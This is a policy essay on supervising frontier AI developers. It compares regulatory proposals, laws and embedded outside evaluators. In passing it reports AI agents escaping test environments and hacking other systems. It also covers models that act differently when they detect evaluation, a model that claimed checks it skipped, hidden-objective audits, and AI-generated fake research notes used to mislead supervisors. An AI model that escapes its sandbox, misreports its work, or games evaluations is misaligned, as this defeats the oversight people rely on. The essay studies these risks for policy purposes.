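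Any such law also has to define which companies it covers. Many proposals cover companies that train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, often 10²⁶ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would instead cover companies that spend more than a certain amount a year on AI research or computing. They point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with too little computing power to reach a 10²⁶ threshold. Lawmakers who set a computing threshold would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing power used to generate training data.

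A spending threshold has gaps too, since a small company might copy a dangerous capability without spending enough to reach the threshold. But regulating the company suits unmeasured effort better than regulating the model, because an official can't tell from testing the finished model whether the company's staff searched thoroughly or listened to an objection. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what a covered company should have to do, so a legislature could combine their threshold with anything from a reporting rule to full supervision.

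The most detailed plan for government examiners is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It would cover developers that have used at least 10²⁶ operations to train a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework, a document describing how it tests for dangers and when it will respond to them. A standing federal team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks, would check that the company followed its framework and that the framework met minimum federal standards. ARI would eventually let private firms help check whether companies follow their frameworks, but would never let them decide whether a framework was adequate.

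ARI would let named senior officials immediately halt a model's training, internal use or release in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This evidence requirement matches the principle that heavy consequences should depend on something the agency can prove.

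ARI's examiners would have less freedom in ordinary cases. Suppose a company's framework meets the federal standards and the company followed it, but an examiner thinks the company searched carelessly for unlisted failures. She could report an imminent danger that the standards had missed. Without such a danger, her main remedy would be to influence the next set of standards, which would draw on examiners' findings. ARI also suggests halting development or deployment while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. If examiners could raise such disputes, one might be able to delay a release just by disagreeing with the company.

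### How US officials restricted two companies' models

At the start of June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance on the tech*. The scheme was voluntary and gave the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

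Within about two weeks, the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's best models and barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic temporarily disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI then made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that both companies considered the government's demands excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. According to Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), officials had lifted both sets of restrictions by the end of July after informal negotiations.

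Officials had serious reason to worry about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos models, which had alarmed the government and business leaders. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, accepted this in *What Should Be Done* (2026). But he complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. Officials with no standard for deciding that a model was safe would refuse every request.

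Ball had an interest in the dispute because of his future employer, but ARI, which wants binding federal standards, also complained that the administration was blocking releases on unspecified criteria. If officials block releases no matter how careful a company is, they give companies no reason to take more care.

Unclear criteria also led to suspicion about officials' motives. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), policy analyst Adam Thierer said the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic", and worried about officials singling out companies they disliked. The later pressure on OpenAI suggests dislike of Anthropic was not the whole explanation. But without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether officials had treated the two companies alike.

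The administration finished its voluntary review framework in early August, but the official who confirmed this gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the framework was still secret a month later and that the companies that had read it were mainly large ones. Groups on the left and right wanted the government to publish it. The government has good reason to hide some test questions, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but that reason doesn't apply to the criteria for a decision, the name of the official who makes it or the way to challenge it.

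A formal appeal might not have helped much. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic would sue while they are preparing to go public. He describes the result as "government by phone call", in which officials say what they want and companies comply because they would rather not risk the consequences of refusing.

The officials were also judging what the models could do, and could see little or nothing of how carefully the companies had worked. So we can learn little from the episode about how well a supervisor with inside access could reward effort. But it does explain why companies that had objected to discretion began asking for a regulator.

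### An industry regulator

Their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The industry pays for it, brokers must join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Thomas proposed a version for AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the idea in June. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan. Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the government.

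Under the Google plan described in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, companies would submit models for review up to 30 days before release. The reviewing body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but later required before a company could deploy a model in the United States. This would be more predictable than a phone call from the White House, but it would mostly cover the safety work that tests can already measure.

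Thomas gives the body more discretion to judge effort. Its staff would examine a developer's practices from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. They could respond to weak practices with extra testing or closer monitoring, while a government agency kept the power to suspend models or impose large fines. A company could appeal to the body's board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court. Thomas would build the agency around the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, because the Securities and Exchange Commission has little technical knowledge of AI.

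Thomas wants most of the board's members to come from outside the industry, in a majority similar to that on FINRA's board, which has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. Only the board could remove its members, so a president could not fire them as he can fire the heads of most agencies. But each independent candidate would need the support of most industry members as well as most independent ones. This requirement should keep out cranks, but it might also keep out effective critics of the companies.

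Thomas also wants each developer to name a safety officer, and these officers to form a committee that could warn the board directly. Like the nuclear industry's INPO teams, they would know what good work looks like. Thomas expects companies to want strict scrutiny of their rivals. That is plausible when a rule hurts one company more than another, but companies that all dislike a rule could quietly be lenient with one another.

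Industry funding is a further concern. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to bond issuers paying the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 crisis. They would have companies pay for shared testing equipment, but would use no industry money to define what counts as safe. They would also tie multiyear funding to guaranteed access, including to models that a company uses only internally, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

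Nguyen and colleagues propose certifying a developer's processes and continuing monitoring instead of a single test result, because models change after a test. That would bring unmeasured effort into the assessment, but someone would still have to judge whether people were following the process in earnest. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but argues that they can't replace public oversight.

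Hassabis wanted the new body to start work before the end of 2026. But by late August the draft executive order to create one had stalled, according to *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* (The Information) and *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026). By early December the administration had not announced one.

On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, though CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reports that it was described as "morally binding". Trump told the companies there should be "tremendous self-regulation". House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short, but Gold and Talcott (2026) noted in *Trump,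 Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that enforcement was unclear. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so Congress may look more closely at AI developers in 2027. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts hearings and subpoenas about how companies test models before release and monitor them afterwards. A subpoena can uncover a careless search, but usually long after the release. WilmerHale also tells companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. That is sensible legal advice, and companies that follow it will probably promise less.

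### Private evaluators and auditors

Leicht wants private evaluators to work inside AI companies. A few people from an outside organization, such as the AI evaluator METR, would read a developer's internal messages, examine logs, sit in the cafeteria and ask to speak to executives. They would investigate incidents and watch safety practices between them. They would have no power to order changes, but they could call someone in government who has that power.

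Leicht prefers outsiders to officials because they already have skills the government lacks and know the companies' safety teams, who might stop talking if an intelligence officer joined the conversation. He adds that they can work for whichever department ends up in charge of AI. He also objects to placing political officials inside private companies, and thinks a layer of outsiders would be less intrusive.

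Leicht's plan splits supervision between evaluators, who have access to the company, and officials, who have discretion over what to do. An evaluator who can't punish a company is less able to bully it, but the official has only a second-hand opinion about the company's effort. The plan also adds another person who could conceal bad news, as the supervisor can in Tirole's model. Leicht recognizes that evaluators may become too friendly with the companies that host them. He suggests rotating them and having more organizations do the work, but accepts that the government would need some capacity to oversee them, and calls this an open problem.

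Ball prefers auditors licensed by the government. They would check that developers follow their own safety frameworks and examine how companies govern the use of AI to build better AI. A company that passed would get a certificate, which could bring protection from some lawsuits, access to government contracts and easier insurance. These benefits could matter a good deal to a developer even if the certificate were optional. Ball notes in *What Should Be Done* that the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, proposes something very close to this. He is affiliated with Fathom, an organization that promotes the idea.

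In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) likewise favours independent standards and audits over a regulator under White House control. Fixed standards appeal to companies because they make unexpected delays less likely. Ball expects companies to recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, an unexpected 30-day delay could use up a quarter of it.

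If auditors judge a company against its own framework, the company can pass by promising little and doing it. Ball accepts this criticism but thinks the leading developers are best placed to write good frameworks for now, and expects auditors to learn enough to improve them. That may be right over several years, but in the meantime an auditor who notices a careless search has no standard for failing it if the framework permits it. The government could let auditors refuse a certificate based on their overall judgment, but they would then have the same discretion as a supervisor, with less public accountability.

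### What current laws let officials do

An earlier example described a developer that runs every listed evaluation before a release but makes little effort to find unlisted failures. The table shows what officials could learn about this lack of effort and what they could do about it.

| Regime | Access | Room for judgment | Consequences | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission can demand records and test models | Broad duties, and power to act on serious risks | Required changes, market restrictions, fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU courts |
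| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Little | Up to $1 million per violation | A court decides the penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Registration, frameworks and incident reports | Some, in writing further rules | Up to $1 million for a first violation | A court decides the penalty |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Frameworks, plus outside audits from 2028 | Auditor's opinion | Auditor can report a failing but not punish it | Depends on what the state does next |
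| UK AI Security Institute | Whatever companies agree to share | Free to choose what to test | None | None needed |
| US federal practice in 2026 | Voluntary previews of new models | Very wide, with secret criteria | Export controls and informal pressure | Informal negotiation |

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They must test their models, including by trying to provoke failures, and must assess and reduce risks that could affect the whole EU market. These standards are broad, so a careless search for failures could itself be a breach.

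A code of practice published in July 2025 makes this more likely. Companies that sign it agree to carry out open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and to promote a healthy risk culture. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses has to show that it meets the Act's requirements in some other way. The Commission could therefore treat the imaginary developer's weak search as a failure to comply, though it would still have to show what adequate testing would have involved.

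The Act also lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk when the Commission's own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission doesn't have to prove a breach, but it must find a danger, so it couldn't use this power against a developer whose search for risks was careless but happened to miss nothing serious.

Before ordering anything, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the company under the Act. If the company offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. The binding commitment resembles a bank's written agreement to fix a problem, but has more legal force.

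A European fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. If a thorough search cost €3 million and officials judged correctly 80 per cent of the time, the company would have reason to search thoroughly if it saw even a 1 per cent chance that a bad finding would lead to that fine. In practice, such a fine is unlikely for weak effort alone, because officials would have to prove a deliberate or negligent breach.

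Access is the weaker part of the system. The Commission can ask for documents and examine a model, but the Act does not give it permanent teams who sit in meetings and get to know the staff. The Commission might never learn about a careless search unless an incident or a complaint led it to ask.

An incident seems to have prompted the Commission's first major cases. On 4 December 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission could not supervise much of the work in which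 a developer is careful or careless.

**American states.** California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who disclose serious dangers, which may be the state's best chance of learning about poor effort. The attorney general can sue a company for failing to follow its own framework. The imaginary developer could face a penalty if it had promised a thorough open-ended search and not done one, but the state would have no similar case if it had promised only the listed evaluations. As ARI points out, the state laws do not guarantee that a framework is adequate.

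The maximum penalty is also low. If a thorough search costs $3 million, a $1 million penalty can't by itself make the search worthwhile, even if a careless company is certain to pay it. Bad publicity and private lawsuits could add to the company's losses, particularly after an accident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that the state has opened registration. For now, the Act relies mainly on registration and reports. But the department already supervises banks and insurers, so New York would have experienced examiners to learn from if it wanted to supervise AI developers.

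Illinois will let outsiders see more of a company's work. It is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor who returns each year may notice that a team searches less than it used to. But a company may release a model months before the next audit, and the auditor can't delay the release.

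The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its researchers can investigate a suspicion without tying it to a legal duty. They can tell a company that its own search missed something, but they can't make it search again. Because the institute depends on developers for access to their next models, it has a reason to be tactful about what it finds.

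## Could an AI supervisor judge safety work well enough to be believed?

An AI supervisor could probably distinguish a developer that investigates warnings from one that ignores them if she could read each company's records and talk freely to its staff. No outsider is yet known to have had that much access. Even an accurate supervisor would struggle to influence a company that gains more from releasing a model early than she can offer it for waiting.

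### Who would do the judging

The European Union's AI Office had a little over 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as engineers, and supervising the largest models was only part of their job. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and advertised salaries of up to £145,000. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, is much smaller. Bennett's plan calls for 75 to 100 supervisors for five developers, which would take up most of the British institute's technical staff.

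The companies are far larger and pay far more. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, write in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 employees at OpenAI alone signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, roughly eight times the British institute's top advertised salary.

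Government testers have still found faults that the companies missed. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the American centre had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over computers the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute had sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. These findings show that officials can search for faults well, which is good preparation for judging other people's searches, but they have had little practice at judging them.

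### Experts disagree about what works

AI supervisors lack the kind of failure record that bank examiners can learn from, and the experts they might hire disagree about which safety work reduces risk.

One safety practice is reading a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before an answer. Korbak, Wang and Balesni consider this so important that they want companies to stop any development that makes it harder, but they also argued in a 2025 paper that the method is imperfect and may be fragile. If a developer spent six months keeping its models' reasoning readable, supervisors might disagree about whether the work was essential or a distraction.

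Good test results can be just as ambiguous. Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI, listed in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), showed that models behave differently when they know they are being evaluated. So if a developer trains against a bad behavior and it disappears from the tests, the model may have improved or may only have learned to recognize a test.

A supervisor can partly avoid this problem by judging diligence instead of results. She may not know whether a method works, but she can ask whether the team had a reason for choosing it, looked for evidence against its conclusion and changed its plans when it found some. However, a team can work diligently on something useless.

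An AI regulator could also create practice cases, which a bank regulator can't easily do. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which could use the model only as an outside customer would, without access to its inner workings or training data, did not. A regulator could use such exercises to learn what a good search looks like and to test its supervisors, although a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one.

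### Two developers with the same scores

Suppose two developers get identical scores on every required test. In about one of every 500 runs, each developer's model reports doing a check that it skipped.

At the first company, three researchers spend a month on this odd result. They find that training rewarded the model for reporting checks whether or not it had done them, and they correct the training. At the second company, an engineer repeats the test 200 times, sees nothing wrong and closes the matter. The clean rerun is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because a fault that appears once in 500 runs has about a two-in-three chance of not appearing in 200.

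Both companies then report the same scores and no open problems. To tell them apart, an official would need most of the following.

| What to read or ask | What it could reveal | How a company could stage it |
|---|---|---|
| Test logs, including abandoned runs | Whether anyone followed up the odd result or only repeated the test | Keep awkward runs out of the official logs |
| Records of computing use | Whether the team ran new experiments | Run cheap experiments with no real purpose |
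| Dated notes and internal messages | Dead ends, arguments and changes of mind | Write convincing notes afterwards |
| Each researcher, separately: "What did you expect, and what surprised you?" | Whether their accounts fit together | Coach them |
| Managers: "What did you postpone for this?" | Whether the search cost the company anything | Name a project that was already late |
| A repeat of one key experiment | Whether the finding holds up | Prepare one good experiment and steer the official to it |

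The official also has to find the odd result among thousands of others. She could ask for a random sample of the problems that staff had closed without finding a cause, plus any others that looked suspicious. She would also need to know enough statistics to see that 200 runs were too few.

She should judge whether each decision was reasonable given what people knew at the time, not simply reward the company that took longer. The second company's engineer may have had five more alarming results to investigate, in which case moving on was sensible. The month of work might also have uncovered a harmless software bug. An official who knows little about the work will be tempted to judge by the time spent instead.

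Staging is a serious threat because it can be much cheaper than searching. In the earlier example, a $3 million search was worthwhile once a bad finding cost the company more than $5 million. But suppose a company can stage a search for $500,000, and the supervisor detects the staging only 30 per cent of the time while still faulting careful companies 20 per cent of the time. A real search then costs $2.5 million more than a staged one and lowers the risk of a bad finding by only 10 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if a bad finding costs more than $25 million. Repeating experiments and interviewing people separately are therefore worth a good deal of an official's time, since they are the hardest checks to fake.

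### What outsiders have achieved with inside access

METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's assessments of the dangers of its models. For a pilot report in 2025, METR read drafts with and without redactions, then got more evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the company's report and the review changed several times as a result. When Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, it gave METR (2026) a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

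METR remained critical despite this cooperation. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim.

A disagreement later in the year shows how much a numerical threshold still leaves to judgment. Anthropic has a safety threshold for AI making its progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but still called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97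 from one of the company's indicators.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

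The public can't easily check who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's opinion, just as they rely on a bank examiner's.

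METR has also compared companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The evaluators had more direct access and editorial independence than in their earlier work. The report is the closest thing in AI to a horizontal examination, though all four companies took part voluntarily.

These reviews are good evidence that outsiders can understand a developer's safety case and find its weak points. They provide less evidence about whether outsiders can judge effort, because the evaluators mostly asked whether the company's conclusions were right, and a company can reach the right conclusion after a careless search.

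### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI began to act on chief executive Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organizations that would work inside the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce is sending staff for six weeks from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described their access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

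Part of METR's assignment comes close to judging unmeasured effort. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR will set its own priorities and look for failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. If it quickly finds something obvious, that will suggest OpenAI didn't look very hard.

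The evaluators will have more trouble with the interviews and messages in the table. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group called Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee approaches Apollo's team without prior approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

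OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The evaluators also won some useful protections. Transluce is taking no payment, can publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But Transluce also accepted terms that a supervisor with legal powers wouldn't have to accept. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on any extra access, and has barred it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

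### Will staff speak freely?

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the three researchers who later wrote the open letter. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact when METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI company. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes.

OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust". It said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It did not publicly describe what they had done. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company mentioned a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR.

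Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company told her it dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. The letter says she had been given this access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it, and reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed.

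The Wall Street Journal later reported that security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, which OpenAI considered unapproved, to talk to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI said this was not the only reason for the dismissals. This account comes second-hand from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

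Outsiders can't tell from this evidence which side is right. A company has good reason to worry about disappearing messages, and so does a supervisor, who may need the record later. But the researchers say the company was still working out its rules during the investigation. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

Fear among the remaining staff could harm supervision even if the dismissals were justified. Suppose five people know that their team abandoned an important search, and each has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator has an 83 per cent chance of hearing about it. If fear reduces each person's chance of mentioning it to 5 per cent, the evaluator's chance of hearing about it falls to 23 per cent.

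A law could help by giving employees the right to speak to the supervisor and forbidding companies from asking what they said. The supervisor could also interview many people routinely, so that talking to her wouldn't single anyone out. Existing whistleblower protections are a poor substitute because they usually cover serious dangers or breaches of the law, and an employee who only thinks a colleague gave up too early may not have seen either.

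### AI as the supervisor's assistant

The AI tools that Tarullo recommends for bank supervisors could help supervisors of AI developers even more, because AI models leave huge written records. At five minutes each, a million transcripts of a model's work would take one official more than 40 years to read. An AI model that picked out the most suspicious 1 per cent would leave about 830 hours of reading, which a small team could finish in a few weeks.

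The supervisor would then depend on the companies she supervises, because they make the best models. If she used a developer's own model to inspect that developer, it might share the blind spots of the model it was checking. The developer could also learn her concerns from her questions, and might change or withdraw the model halfway through her work.

She could use a competitor's model instead, or run an openly available one on the agency's computers. The competitor's model may miss similar problems, and the open one may be weaker. It would help to compare results from several models, and to hide some known faults in the transcripts to see how many each model finds. A model also can't find a problem that nobody wrote down, so she would still need to talk to people.

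Companies can use the same tools to deceive her. An AI model could invent a month of believable research notes, including dead ends, in an afternoon. The notes in the table would then be much weaker evidence than the computing records, interviews and repeated experiments.

### How developers could influence their supervisors

Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture its regulators. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, 13 advocacy, ten influence over academics, nine control of information, and seven the high status of people in the industry. These are informed opinions and don't show how often influence changed a decision.

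The greatest risk for a supervisor is that developers control the information she relies on. A bank examiner can compare a bank's claims with market prices and decades of research, but only AI developers can study their newest models before release. They could shape her idea of good safety work without asking for leniency.

Evaluators' financial and career interests could also bias their judgment. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of the four evaluators, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Evaluators who hope to be bought by OpenAI have a reason to judge it favorably. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should help in individual cases.

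People already move between the companies and the organizations that check them. Wang worked at OpenAI, led a team at the UK institute and then returned to OpenAI. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo, which is now assessing the company he joined. But both later urged OpenAI to let outside auditors in, so these moves can also make a company more open. Because so few experts are available, an agency that refused to hire anyone from a developer would probably lose more in skill than it gained in independence.

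### Would developers believe the promise?

Some features of the industry make a supervisor's promises easier to believe. She would deal with only a few companies, several times a year, so a developer that relied on one of her promises would soon learn whether she kept it. News also spreads quickly in a small field. For example, within days of OpenAI's announcement, researchers were publicly comparing its terms with what Altman had promised.

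Competition between developers makes the supervisor's task harder, because careful work often delays them. Suppose investigating an odd result delays a release by a month, and the supervisor judges correctly 80 per cent of the time. Even if the company is certain that she will act, a bad finding from her has to delay the release by more than 1.7 months to make the investigation worthwhile. This threshold is the same whether a month is worth $10 million or $1 billion, because the costs of both delays rise in proportion. If the company only half believes that she will act, the delay has to exceed 3.3 months.

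A race makes this worse. If being first makes the first month after a release worth three times as much as each later month, the delay has to exceed about 2.3 months even when the company fully believes her. That is much longer than the two or three weeks that an opinion might justify.

She could instead make careful work less costly. If the odd result suggested no immediate danger, she could let the company release the model to a limited group of customers during the investigation. If that saved three quarters of the month's value, a threatened delay of about two weeks would be enough in the absence of a race.

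Rival jurisdictions weaken the threat further. If a company earns a quarter of its revenue in Europe, a delay there costs it only a quarter as much as a worldwide one. European officials acting alone would need to threaten a delay of almost seven months to outweigh a month lost everywhere. The company could also ask its home government to intervene. Officials in several countries could agree to act together, but each would have to trust the others' judgment of work they had not seen themselves.

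Changes of government also give companies reason for doubt. A company that hires a larger safety team in 2027 to please one administration can't be sure that the next one, in 2029, will value it.

The threat of a delayed release also does little about models that companies use internally. If a new model speeds up a developer's own research, the company keeps that benefit while customers wait. If its research moves twice as fast, the company makes as much progress during a month-long review as it used to make in two months. To influence such work, a supervisor would need to see models before the company relied on them internally and be able to delay that use too.
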